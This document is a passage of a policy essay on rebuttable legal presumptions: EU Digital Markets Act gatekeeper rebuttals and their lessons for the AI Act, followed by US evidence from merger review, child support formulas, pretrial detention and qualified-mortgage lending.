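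The Grand Chamber, a large panel of the court's judges, heard the appeal on May 12, 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) describes the appeal as the first gatekeeper case to get that far. On October 15, Advocate General Biondi, whose opinion advises the court but doesn't bind it, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) analyzes the opinion in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi kept the requirement of a "high degree of plausibility" and explained more plainly that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses".

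Biondi also called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. A good reason to keep the word out of the standard of proof is that it describes how often the legislators expected rebuttals to succeed, not how strong the evidence must be in any one case. If the thresholds catch many platforms that aren't gateways, an official who honestly applies a demanding standard will still accept many rebuttals.

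The standard has little precedent in EU case law. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. A 2026 judgment on Meta repeats the phrase, citing ByteDance. Schrepel also contrasts the DMA with ordinary EU competition law, under which the Commission must prove that a company broke the rules and the company may bring new evidence to court.

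The Court of Justice had not ruled on the appeal, case C-627/24 P, by early December 2026. Its judgment may leave parts of the standard open, since the Court asked Biondi to address only some of ByteDance's arguments.

### Why Messenger could not borrow Gmail's exemption

Meta's arguments about Messenger fell short of the standard. Meta told the Commission that Messenger carried no more than 5% of the traffic between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area, and that email carried far more. It also cited a finding that 73% of users had more than one messaging service, which would make those users easier to reach elsewhere.

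*Judgment of the General Court* (2026) upheld the Commission's rejection of Meta's arguments. Meta had calculated the 5% figure with a method from competition law and hadn't explained why it suited the DMA. The 73% figure came from Germany in a single year and didn't show how much time people spent on each service. Millions of businesses used Messenger, well above the threshold of 10,000. The judges refused to consider further evidence that Meta submitted in court because the Commission had never seen it.

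Meta then argued that the Commission had discriminated against it by rejecting its arguments about Messenger after declining to designate Gmail, Outlook.com, iMessage and Samsung's browser. This is the equal-treatment argument Volokh describes in his account of slippery slopes. The court rejected it because the Commission must judge each case individually and isn't bound by its earlier decisions about other companies. It also held that equal treatment applies only to comparable situations, and that Meta hadn't shown Messenger's was comparable.

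The judges identified one concrete difference between Gmail and Messenger. A Gmail user can write to somebody with an Outlook address, but Messenger's users couldn't freely exchange messages with users of other services, so a business that wants to reach people on Messenger has to go through Meta.

Meta's argument was also weaker because it compared Messenger with all the calls and emails in Europe, and almost any service looks small beside that total. European telecoms regulators reported that Messenger was the second most widely used messaging app in the countries surveyed, after WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. The argument for Bing was stronger because Bing was small within its own category, internet search.

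This ruling makes it harder for exceptions to multiply, since a company has to explain why an earlier release applies to its own facts. But outsiders also learn less from each decision. If earlier cases don't bind the Commission, they can't easily become a list of known exemptions.

The judgment also widened the Commission's discretion. Article 3(5) says the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company's arguments are good enough, and the court took this to mean that the Commission can choose whether to open one. Four months later Biondi read the same word differently, and according to Schrepel, his opinion concludes that the Commission cannot reject such arguments without investigating. The court's remark didn't affect the result in Meta's case, because Meta's arguments had failed anyway, but the disagreement matters for companies whose arguments succeed, because on the court's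 reading the Commission could still decline to investigate.

### How Marketplace got out

Meta won on Facebook Marketplace, though for reasons that had little to do with the rebuttal standard. The DMA covers Marketplace only if businesses use it to offer goods or services to consumers. Many businesses sold through personal profiles, so the Commission needed a proxy to count them. It borrowed Meta's internal term "power seller" and applied it to anyone with at least 28 listings in a month, 80% or more of them in the same category. By that measure, Marketplace had over 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, more than ten times the threshold.

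On July 31, 2023, four weeks after notifying the Commission, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category, and to five for vehicles, car parts and property. A seller with 28 listings counted as a power seller only if at least 23 were in one category, so nobody could qualify any longer. The Commission still designated Marketplace in September. It reasoned that it had to look at the previous three years, and that someone who listed 20 pieces of furniture a month might still be a business.

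The court annulled that part of the decision in June 2026. It held that the three-year period applies to the numerical thresholds, but that whether Marketplace was the kind of service the DMA covers depended on the facts on the day of the decision. It also found that the Commission hadn't properly explained how businesses could still use Marketplace after the change. *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, describes the factors the Commission relied on as "hypothetical and incomplete".

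Meta introduced further restrictions in December 2023 and January 2024, and in April 2025, before the ruling, the Commission accepted that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users and lifted the designation. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) therefore calls the ruling largely procedural. The ruling still had some effect, because an annulment voids a decision from the start, while the Commission's repeal applied only from April 2025.

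Marketplace clearly shows how a company can avoid the gatekeeper presumption by redesigning its product, without having to rebut it. Meta kept the service but dropped the business users who had brought it under the DMA. It is debatable whether this defeated the law's purpose. Fewer businesses depended on Marketplace afterward, so fewer needed protection from Meta, but those that had sold there lost some of their access to customers.

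### The decisions that judges rarely see

Apple's cases concerned the scope of the system more than the standard for rebutting the presumption. In July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenges to its designation for the App Store and for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple runs five app stores for its different devices and had objected to the Commission treating them as a single service. Had it won, each store would have had to cross the user thresholds separately to trigger the presumption, which would have given companies another way to avoid it.

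Apple had also challenged the Commission's handling of iMessage. SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026) explains that the Commission had classified iMessage as a core platform service, a type of service the DMA can regulate, but later decided not to designate Apple for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026), the press release on Apple's cases, reports that the actions on iMessage were inadmissible. Apple had no DMA duties for iMessage, but it could not use these actions to have the classification removed.

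A successful rebuttal is more likely to reach a court if a competitor objects. Opera, which makes a rival browser, went to court to have Microsoft Edge designated a gatekeeper and lost (Stanciuc, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, September 2026).

The published judgments might not reveal erosion, such as the Commission gradually accepting weaker evidence. Companies sue when the Commission rejects their rebuttals and have little reason to sue when it accepts them, so judges mostly decide whether the Commission was too strict. The rulings on TikTok and Messenger describe a high bar, but 12 of the 15 services cleared or avoided it, and judges have examined few of those releases.

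### Sorting or bargaining

The Commission appears to have been right to accept most of these rebuttals. Nearly all the released services trail a rival that it did designate: Bing trails Google Search, Edge and Samsung's browser trail Chrome, and Apple Maps trails Google Maps. The threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, measures a service's absolute size but not how far it trails the leader. The DMA's preamble lets the Commission consider a service's importance relative to the overall scale of that kind of activity, so these rebuttals corrected a known weakness in the threshold.

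The results also vary within companies. ByteDance lost on TikTok and won on TikTok Ads. Microsoft won all four of its rebuttals, but the Commission still designated it for Windows and LinkedIn. If political weight or good relations decided these cases, the same company would probably do about equally well each time. The Commission also rejected both of Meta's rebuttals despite the company's access to officials. Besides the six meetings, Meta had answered at least seven requests for information before notifying.

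The acceptance rate has risen from seven of ten in the first round to five of five since. This is probably because the first round captured the largest platforms, so later services were closer to the threshold and had better arguments. The presumption could also be eroding, but five cases are too few to tell.

The presumption still leaves room for bargaining. The Commission decides which rebuttals to accept outright, which to investigate and which to reject, and it is hard for an outsider to distinguish arguments that "manifestly call into question" a presumption from those that "clearly and comprehensively" defeat it. TikTok's lawyers could reasonably ask why being a challenger helped Bing but not TikTok. The best answer is that TikTok was large and growing fast, while Bing had been a distant second for years. Courthouse News reports that ByteDance still presented TikTok as a "scrappy challenger"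 at the 2026 hearing, while EU regulators defended the designation.

Wrongly releasing a service from the presumption also does less harm here than a similar mistake might in AI. If a browser later becomes an important gateway, the harm will build over months or years, and the Commission can designate it then. By the earlier calculation, this favors making the presumption fairly easy to rebut.

### What carries over to the AI Act

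The General Court's reading of the burden of proof should carry over most easily to the AI Act. The DMA's preamble contains the same ambiguous phrase as the Commission's AI guidelines, "burden of adducing evidence", and the court treated it as putting the burden of proof on the company. Article 52 of the AI Act is also worded almost identically to Article 3(5) of the DMA.

"Manifestly" is harder to apply to the AI Act, because the DMA uses it to decide who gets an investigation, and the AI Act has no investigation stage. If the Commission lifted the presumption for every AI model whose provider raised a highly plausible doubt, rebuttal would be easier than under the DMA, because the doubt would end the matter instead of starting an investigation. If the Commission required the provider to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, as Article 52 of the AI Act says, rebuttal would be harder,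 and the DMA rulings on "manifestly" would offer little guidance.

An AI developer that cited another company's exemption would probably fare no better than Meta did, because the court relied on general principles of EU law that apply well beyond digital markets. This offers some protection against the paradox of the heap, since a developer couldn't win an exemption merely by showing that its model was slightly above an exempt one. It would have to show that the two situations were comparable, which is difficult if the earlier decision is confidential.

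The Marketplace ruling could help AI providers whose models turn out weaker than forecast while the Commission is still deliberating. If the legality of a decision depends on the facts when the Commission adopts it, such a provider could insist that officials consider the model's actual test results. The guidelines complicate this because they compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A court might have to decide whether to compare the new results with those older models.

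AI developers mostly cannot escape the presumption as Meta did, by falling back below the threshold. A platform can lose users, but a developer cannot undo the computation that went into a model. A developer that wants to stay below 10^25 operations must plan for that before training, or argue about which operations count.

A platform has no duties under the DMA until the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, and it then has six months to comply. Apple therefore had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage while the Commission investigated. Even a weak rebuttal can be worth filing if it delays designation by five months. AI providers don't have this incentive because their duties continue while the Commission considers their rebuttals, so fewer weak cases should reach it.

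The most successful argument under the DMA, that a platform is large in absolute terms but well behind the leaders, may be even more useful under the AI Act. Most of the released platforms fit that description. The DMA treats a platform's position relative to the leaders as one consideration among several, whereas the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Providers of models behind the frontier can therefore make the argument Microsoft made for Bing, with a firmer basis in the text of the law.

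## Long-run records of how often presumptions are overcome

Fifteen gatekeeper rebuttals are too few to show whether exceptions multiply over time. American courts and agencies have applied some rebuttable presumptions for decades, and researchers have counted the results for mergers, child support and pretrial detention. Judges and officials weakened the merger presumption. Parents often avoid the child support presumption by negotiating. The detention presumption seems too strong, because it keeps low-risk people in jail.

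### Mergers

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled against a merger that would have given one bank at least 30% of its local market. The Court held that a merger is presumptively illegal if it gives a firm an undue share of a market and significantly increases concentration. The merging companies can overcome this presumption only with evidence "clearly" showing that the merger is unlikely to harm competition. The Court said that 30% was too much but didn't say how small a share would be safe.

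The federal appeals court in Washington lightened the companies' burden in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a case about makers of underground drilling rigs. The government wanted the companies to show clearly that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. The court rejected this standard because a company that has to disprove harm "clearly" must in effect win the whole case. Under the decision, the government first shows high concentration, and the companies then have to produce evidence that the market shares are misleading. The stronger the government's figures, the more evidence the companies need, but the government keeps the burden of persuasion.

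This was close to a move from Morgan's theory of presumptions to Thayer's. Congress hadn't changed the statute and the Supreme Court hadn't overruled its 1963 decision, but the same market shares now counted for less. The court had a reasonable case for the change, because buyers purchased so few drilling rigs each year that a single contract could shift the market shares, making concentration a poor proxy there.

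#### The moving threshold

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the job of reviewing mergers, set numerical thresholds in guidelines. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Suppose six firms have 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% of a market. The HHI is

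25² + 20² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,850

If the two smallest firms merge, they contribute 20² = 400 instead of 10² + 10² = 200. The HHI rises by 200, to 2,050. Whether the guidelines count against this merger depends on which year's version applies.

| Guidelines | HHI after the merger | Increase | Consequence | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800 | 100 or more | The Department of Justice is likely to challenge | Yes |
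| 1992 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | Presumption of harm | Yes |
| 2010 | Above 2,500 | More than 200 | Presumption of harm | No |
| 2023 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | Presumption of harm | Yes |

The 2023 guidelines also presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100, which recalls the 1963 case. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) lists the return to the older concentration threshold among the most significant changes. The agencies confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep the guidelines (JD Supra, *Here to Stay?*), though many observers had expected the Trump administration to drop them. *MA Review in the AI Era*, an industry paper published by The App Association in June 2026, also notes that they survived the change of government.

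Regulators raised the threshold in 2010 and lowered it 13 years later by rewriting their own guidelines under the same statute. The guidelines don't bind judges, however, so lowering the threshold did not reverse *Baker Hughes*.

#### What the FTC did near the line

The FTC's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) compares these thresholds with the agency's decisions. FTC staff reviewed internal memos from investigations of mergers between competitors, covering fiscal years 1996 to 2011. For each of 1,359 markets, they recorded the HHI and whether the agency sought relief, for example by trying to block the deal, or closed the matter. A deal that the companies abandoned after a full investigation counts as enforcement. The percentages below, and the figures that exclude oil, come from the report's counts.

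| HHI after the merger | Markets where the FTC sought relief | Same, excluding oil |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 56 of 140 (40%) | 0 of 43 |
| 1,800–1,999 | 34 of 57 (60%) | 0 of 13 |
| 2,000–2,399 | 68 of 117 (58%) | 20 of 57 (35%) |
| 2,400–2,999 | 99 of 138 (72%) | 69 of 103 (67%) |
| 3,000–3,999 | 153 of 214 (71%) | 132 of 192 (69%) |
| 4,000–4,999 | 104 of 119 (87%) | 102 of 117 (87%) |
| 5,000–6,999 | 255 of 285 (89%) | 244 of 274 (89%) |
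| 7,000 and above | 286 of 289 (99%) | 274 of 277 (99%) |

The 1992 thresholds applied for almost the whole period. About 1,200 markets met them, and the FTC sought relief in 83%. That rate overstates how firm the presumption was near the thresholds, because most of those markets were far above them. Outside the oil industry, 69 markets met the thresholds with an HHI below 2,400, and the FTC sought relief in only 20 of them, none with an HHI below 2,000. The threshold applied in practice was therefore higher than the published one well before 2010, when the agencies raised the published one and said the new guidelines better reflected their practice.

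The FTC was much stricter in oil. It sought relief in 56 markets with an HHI below 1,800, where the guidelines created no presumption. This supports Wilson's warning against judging a doctrine by its wording alone.

Some arguments reliably overcame the presumption. In a subset of 186 investigations, the FTC took no action in any case where its staff concluded that new competitors could easily enter the market, meaning that entry was likely, timely and large enough to matter. This exception had almost become a rule, with judgment needed only to decide whether entry was easy.

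The figures are a poor guide to mergers in general. They cover only deals that worried the FTC enough for it to demand more information, and they leave out 86 that the companies withdrew during the investigation and 46 that staff closed after a quick look. Some companies would never have proposed a merger they expected to be blocked. Just 20 large mergers account for more than half the markets counted. The FTC may also have closed some cases near the threshold because it expected to lose them in court under *Baker Hughes*. If so, the weaker rebuttal standard had effects that don't appear in court judgments.

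### Child support

Each US state has a child support formula based on facts such as the parents' incomes and the number of children. Since 1989, federal law has required every state to presume that the formula gives the right amount. A judge may order a different amount after finding, in writing or on the record, that the formula's amount would be unjust or inappropriate in the particular case.

States must also measure how often this happens. They have to review their formulas every four years using data from actual cases. The Federal Register's *Flexibility, Efficiency, and Modernization in Child Support Enforcement Programs* (2016) revised this requirement. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Child Support* (2026), states count departures, or "deviations", to ensure that they stay limited and appropriate under criteria that consider the child's best interests.

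| State | Sample | Departures from the formula | How reviewers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,343 orders, July 2023 to June 2024 | 16% | Court files from ten counties |
| Oregon | 367 orders, July 2023 to June 2024 | 2% (seven orders) | Rebuttals recorded in the support calculation |
| Wisconsin | 6,339 cases filed from 2017 to 2020 | 36%, with another 27% unclear | Researchers worked out the formula amount themselves |

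Differences in measurement probably explain part of the 18-fold gap between Wisconsin's and Oregon's departure rates. *The Use of Child Support Guidelines in Wisconsin* (Bartfeld, Bea and Koo, 2025) compares each order with the amount that the formula would have given, so its count includes departures that nobody had called departures. In half of these cases, the court had ordered no support although the formula required some. The method also counts some orders as departures when they aren't, because it couldn't allow for some legitimate adjustments, such as a parent's payments for health insurance.

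Wisconsin judges must state their reasons for departing from the formula. Bartfeld and colleagues found written reasons in only 16% to 50% of departures, depending on the type of case. Judges may have given their reasons aloud in the others, which the law allows, but the researchers had no transcripts. Across the most common types of case, about a third of departures had a written reason. A review that counted only departures with written reasons would have put Wisconsin's departure rate at roughly 12%, below California's.

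#### Reasons and agreements

The written reasons were mostly about household costs and agreements between the parents. Among divorces where the mother had sole custody and the order was below the formula, medical or health insurance costs appeared in 30% of the files, an agreement between the parents in 28%, and a parent's earnings or ability to work in only 4%.

California's statute lists the parents' agreement as a ground for rebutting the child support formula, alongside a paying parent's extraordinarily high income and a child's special medical needs. Unlike health insurance, an agreement isn't a direct reason to think that the formula gave the wrong amount for a particular family. The Judicial Council of California found more deviations in agreed orders than in contested orders or default orders, which are made when a parent doesn't take part.

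In Wisconsin, the result departed from the formula in 57% of cases when the parents reached an agreement, compared with 23% when a judge or court commissioner decided. Agreement may explain only part of this gap, because parents who agree are more likely to be divorcing, to have higher incomes and to share custody, and departures are more common in all those groups.

Still, of the three records, this one has the clearest evidence of negotiated exceptions. The parents know their circumstances better than the state does, and many of their agreements may be sensible. But the presumption exists to protect the child, who takes no part in the negotiation, and no opponent is in court to point out a bad deal. In 30% of the agreed cases, the parents settled on no support order when the formula called for one. In straightforward cases where the mother had sole custody and the order was missing, whether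 agreed or not, it would have been worth a median of $525 a month.

#### Did the presumption erode?

California's deviation rate hardly changed between its last two reviews, from 15% in 2021 to 16% in 2025. In Wisconsin, courts followed the formula in 37% of cases filed between 1996 and 2007 and in the same share of those filed between 2017 and 2020. If each exception made the next much easier to get, Wisconsin's rate should have fallen noticeably over those two decades.

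Although the total was stable, the share of divorces that followed the formula fell from 37% to 30%, while the share of paternity cases, which mostly involve unmarried parents, rose from 37% to 42%. Some of the fall among divorces may reflect the growth of shared custody, for which departures from the formula are more common.

A more worrying change is the near doubling, from 20% to 38%, in the share of cases with no support order where the formula called for one, or where the file had too little information to tell. Bartfeld and colleagues link part of the rise to a decline in orders based on assumed incomes or issued in a parent's absence. That decline may well be an improvement, since parents often couldn't pay such orders, but it also means that a growing share of outcomes is hard to check against the formula.

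### Pretrial detention

A presumption can also fail by being too hard to overcome. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge may jail a defendant before trial if no conditions of release would reasonably ensure that the defendant returns to court and that the public is safe. The act presumes that detention is necessary for certain charges, including drug crimes with a maximum sentence of at least ten years, some gun crimes, and sex offenses against minors. The presumption applies to about 43% of federal cases, excluding those of defendants without legal immigration status.

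The presumption is formally weak. The defendant has to produce only some evidence against it, and the government still has to persuade the judge that detention is necessary. Many courts give the presumption some weight even after the defendant produces that evidence, a compromise between Thayer's and Morgan's views that a federal appeals court adopted in *United States v. Jessup* (1985). If the defendant offers nothing, the judge must still consider the other evidence before ordering detention.

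In practice the presumption seems to be much stronger. Austin's *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates* (2017) compared defendants at the same level of risk who did and did not face the presumption. It measured risk with a scoring tool that the federal courts use, which places defendants in five categories by how likely they are to miss court, be arrested again or break their conditions of release. *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited* (2024), by Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, repeated the comparison with newer cases. Both studies left out defendants without legal immigration status, whom judges rarely release.

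| Risk category | Released, 2005–2015: no presumption | Released, 2005–2015: presumption | Released, 2016–2022: no presumption | Released, 2016–2022: presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 94% | 68% | 86% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 71% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% | 49% | 43% |
| 4 | 33% | 32% | 27% | 26% |
| 5 (highest) | About equal | About equal | 14% | 16% |

The presumption made almost no difference for the highest-risk defendants, whom judges usually detained anyway. The gap in release rates with and without the presumption was largest among the lowest-risk defendants. If judges had released defendants in the two lowest risk categories at the same rates with the presumption as without it, they would have released about 5,500 more people between 2016 and 2022.

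That calculation assumes that the presumption explains the whole gap, which is doubtful. Nearly all serious drug charges carry the presumption, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the charge. About half of the lowest-risk defendants with the presumption faced sex charges, and a judge may reasonably consider the seriousness of a possible new offense as well as its likelihood. This explanation is weaker for the second category, where drug charges dominate and the gap was still 16 percentage points.

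There is little sign that the presumption catches dangers the scoring tool misses. Among released defendants in the lowest risk category, police arrested 0.4% for a new violent offense whether or not the presumption applied, and about 1% missed court in both groups. This comparison isn't conclusive, since judges presumably released the safest of the defendants who faced the presumption. Judges revoked release for breaking conditions in 14% of the presumption cases and 2% of the others, but they had also imposed nearly twice as many special conditions on the presumption group, so those defendants had more conditions they could break.

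#### Why a weak presumption had such strong effects

One explanation is that people misunderstand the presumption. Even the 2017 article by Austin, who worked for the federal courts' administrative office, wrongly said that defendants had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that they posed no danger. The 2024 article corrects the mistake. *Freedom Denied*, a law school clinic's study of federal bail hearings, also found that judges misapply the presumption, according to a summary on the Volokh Conspiracy.

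The presumption also influences pretrial services officers, who advise the judge on release and are not allowed to take it into account. They recommended release for 94% of the lowest-risk defendants not subject to the presumption but only 67% of those subject to it, a wider gap than in the judges' own decisions. A defendant subject to the presumption may therefore also arrive at the hearing with an unfavorable recommendation, which remains even if the defendant rebuts the presumption.

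Federal release rates fell from 76% in 1983 to 29% in 2024, and Austin and colleagues attribute this almost directly to the 1984 act and its presumption. That claim seems too strong. The act also allowed judges to detain people as dangerous, which they previously couldn't do, and immigration cases now make up a much larger share of the total. Release has become rarer even for low-risk defendants to whom the presumption doesn't apply.

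A committee of federal judges endorsed narrowing the presumption in 2017. Senators introduced bills to narrow it in 2021, 2023 and March 2026. The latest, the *Smarter Pretrial Detention for Drug Charges Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. The law has not changed. This fits Gillette's account of why laws are hard to reverse, since few organized groups lobby for people in jail awaiting trial.

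### What a deviation rate can show

Suppose that decision-makers set aside a presumption in 2% of cases. The line may be excellent, with only 2% of cases caught by mistake, all of which end in a successful rebuttal. Or the line may be wrong in 40% of cases, but only a tenth of the people affected contest it and only half of those succeed:

0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.02

The rate is the same, but in the second situation 38% of all cases end with the wrong result. Rebuttals may be rare because they cost too much, because the standard is too high, or because the people affected don't know they can object.

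Oregon's seven rebuttals in 367 orders raise this problem. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Case Data Report for the Child Support Guidelines Project* (2024) suggests that the formula may already be fair. It also suggests that parents and professionals may be uncomfortable with rebuttals and may get the amount they want in other ways, such as omitting the calculation, agreeing on a different figure or adjusting the numbers they enter.

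Other figures in the report make the favorable explanation harder to accept. Officials or courts issued 60% of the orders by default, without a hearing or a signed agreement, so in most cases nobody was there to rebut the presumption. For 22% of the parents ordered to pay, the calculation assumed a minimum-wage income with no supporting facts. Only 56% of those parents made any payment during the review period, compared with 80% of all parents ordered to pay. Some had probably been told to pay more than they could afford, and a rebuttal might have helped them. All seven parents whose orders included a rebuttal paid something, although seven is too few to prove much.

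High rates are just as ambiguous. The European Commission accepted 12 of 15 gatekeeper rebuttals, but this counts only companies that chose to file. Wisconsin's 36% is a share of all cases, including those in which nobody argued about the formula. The two rates can't be compared without knowing how many eligible parties tried to rebut the presumption.

In the FTC's data, exceptions cluster near the threshold and almost disappear at very high concentrations, as one would expect if officials were weighing evidence. In the detention data, the presumption has the largest effect on the defendants it fits worst. An overall rate would not show either pattern. Researchers could detect the second pattern only because they had a measure of risk that didn't depend on the charge, and because more than half of defendants weren't subject to the presumption and could serve as a comparison.

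### Reasons, data and appeals as safeguards

A duty to give written reasons should discourage careless exceptions and let others check them later, but Wisconsin's experience suggests that it does little when nobody enforces it. Parents who have agreed on an amount won't complain that the judge failed to explain it, and if the judge does give a reason, "the parents agreed" could justify any amount.

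Unpublished reasons can still be useful if someone eventually counts them. The FTC's staff wrote detailed internal memos on each merger, but outsiders learned of the pattern only when the agency published its totals. It had released an earlier set in December 2008, less than two years before it raised the threshold.

Regular data reporting reveals drift that no single decision shows, provided that reviewers don't count only the cases that officials label as exceptions. Wisconsin's researchers found most of the departures by redoing the calculation. A regulator of AI models could similarly test exempted models after release and compare the results with their providers' forecasts. It would have too few cases for statistics, so it would need to publish each decision with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

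Data alone may not lead to reform. Two studies, seven years apart, reported that the detention presumption affects low-risk defendants most, but Congress has left it in place. The four-year reviews of child support have an advantage because federal law requires each state to reconsider its formula in light of the data.

Appeals depend on someone having both a reason and the means to bring one. When parents agree on child support, neither has a reason to appeal. Merging companies have both, and so does the government, which brought the appeal in *Baker Hughes* and lost. But consumers can't appeal when the FTC closes an investigation. As in the gatekeeper cases, judges therefore seldom hear that officials have applied a presumption too weakly, and over many years this may make presumptions easier to rebut.

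Defendants in jail have strong reasons to appeal, and appeals courts have confirmed that the government keeps the burden of persuasion. Those rulings settled the law, but not how judges and pretrial officers apply it at thousands of short hearings. Few of those defendants can wait for a higher court to correct a mistake, since a successful appeal doesn't restore the time already spent in jail.

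## A natural experiment in mortgage lending

US mortgage lending helps show what people would have done without a presumption, which counts of successful rebuttals can't show. From January 2014, a new rule gave lenders complete protection from one kind of lawsuit on some home loans, a rebuttable presumption on others and no protection on the rest. One of the rule's main limits applied to only part of the market, so economists could compare the loans it covered with similar loans that were exempt. They call this a natural experiment because a change in the law, rather than a researcher, determined which loans were treated differently.

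Lenders cut back sharply on loans that left them with no protection. It is much less clear whether they also saw a rebuttable presumption as worse than a safe harbor.

### Three levels of protection

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that a borrower could repay a home loan. This is a standard, so a lender can't be sure in advance that a court will find its judgment reasonable. A borrower may sue over a violation within three years, or raise it at any later time as a defense if the lender tries to foreclose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that wrote the detailed rule, estimated that a lender that lost would owe almost $30,000 in a borrower's suit and over $50,000 in a foreclosure case, plus legal costs.

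Congress also created a category called the "qualified mortgage", for which lenders could presume that they had met the standard. Such a loan can't last more than 30 years, carry fees above about 3% of its value, or let the borrower pay only interest. The CFPB added that, for a loan to qualify, the borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, could take up no more than 43% of monthly income before tax. For a household earning $8,000 a month, the limit was $3,440.

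The strength of the presumption depended on the loan's price. If the annual rate was less than 1.5 percentage points above the average for comparable loans to low-risk borrowers, the presumption was conclusive, and the lender had a safe harbor. At 1.5 points or more, the borrower could rebut the presumption by proving, for example, that the household had too little left to live on after paying its debts. A lender could still make a loan that wasn't a qualified mortgage, but it had no presumption to rely on if the borrower sued.

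The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020), which later revised the rule, recounts how the agency arrived at two presumptions. The statute didn't make clear whether Congress wanted a rebuttable presumption or a conclusive one. The CFPB read it as creating a rebuttable presumption, then used its power to adjust the law to make the presumption conclusive for cheaper loans. It reasoned that a high price indicates a risky loan, that people who take expensive loans tend to have fewer options, and that the worst abuses before the crisis had involved expensive loans.

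The CFPB also temporarily exempted from the 43% limit any loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would be willing to buy. These two companies, under federal control since 2008, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. An exempt loan still had to meet the conditions on fees and loan features to count as a qualified mortgage. The exemption was due to end in January 2021, or earlier if the companies left federal control. Until then, the 43% limit mattered mainly for "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

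### How to measure a pile-up

If lenders and borrowers value the protection on one side of a threshold, loans should cluster just inside it, a pattern economists call bunching. To measure bunching, researchers estimate how many loans would have been there anyway. They usually fit a smooth curve to the distribution away from the threshold, extend the curve across it, and compare the actual number of loans with the curve.

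DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, couldn't use this method, because the distribution of debt ratios was not smooth to begin with. It already dropped sharply at 45%, where Fannie Mae's software rejected most applications, and many lenders had copied that limit for their jumbo loans. They used the exempt loans as a guide instead. For each one-point band of the debt ratio, they divided the number of loans by the number with ratios of 38% or less, which the rule should not have affected. They then assumed that

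expected jumbo figure for 2014 = jumbo figure for 2013 + change in the figure for exempt loans

Suppose that in 2013 lenders made 10 jumbo loans in the 44% band for every 100 at or below 38%. Suppose also that the same figure for exempt loans rose from 12 in 2013 to 13 in 2014. Without the rule, the jumbo figure should also have risen by one, to 11. If it fell to 5 instead, six loans are missing for every 100 at or below 38%.

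Adding up the missing loans in each band above 43% gives the total shortfall, and adding up the surplus just below 43% gives the number of loans that moved below the limit. The difference is the number of loans that lenders never made. When DeFusco and colleagues tested the method on the years 2000 to 2013, before the rule existed, its errors centered on zero, and its estimates were within 10% of the true number in more than half of the bands.

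### What lenders did at the debt line

Of every 100 fixed-rate jumbo loans that lenders would otherwise have made above the 43% line in 2014, about 20 moved below the line and 15 disappeared from the market. With adjustable-rate loans included, about a third moved below the line and 10% disappeared. Some borrowers seem to have got under the line by taking adjustable-rate loans, because the lower rates on those loans reduced their measured debt ratio. The limit was meant to keep payments affordable, but the payments on these loans could rise later.

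DeFusco and colleagues also compared interest rates on jumbo loans on either side of the line, before and after the rule. Rates above it rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points relative to those below, which would add $13,000 to $20,000 to the cost of an average jumbo loan ($640,000) over 30 years. The increase began at exactly 43% and was about the same at every higher ratio. This suggests that lenders were charging for the lost legal protection, because a charge for the borrower's debt would have grown with the debt.

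An increase that small can't explain why so many loans disappeared. Earlier research implied that it would lead borrowers to reduce their loans by less than half a percent, but a typical borrower with a ratio of 45% would have had to borrow about 4.4% less to get below the line. Most of the fall therefore came from lenders refusing to make the loans. Lenders that relied on brokers and other intermediaries cut back most. Among jumbo loans, the share made through intermediaries fell by about 30 percentage points above the line relative to the share below it. A lender's defense in court would depend on the borrower's paperwork, and a lender can't easily check how carefully an intermediary collected it.

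The CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) found a larger effect. The agency obtained application records from nine large lenders for 2013 to 2016 and compared loans that qualified for the exemption with loans that didn't. It estimated that the rule had eliminated 63% to 70% of these lenders' non-qualifying home-purchase loans above the debt line, or 9,000 to 12,000 loans over three years. That was at most 2% of all the home-purchase loans they approved. A borrower refused by one lender could try another, so the market as a whole probably lost a smaller share. The effect on people refinancing was milder and faded after 2014, perhaps because they had already shown that they could make payments.

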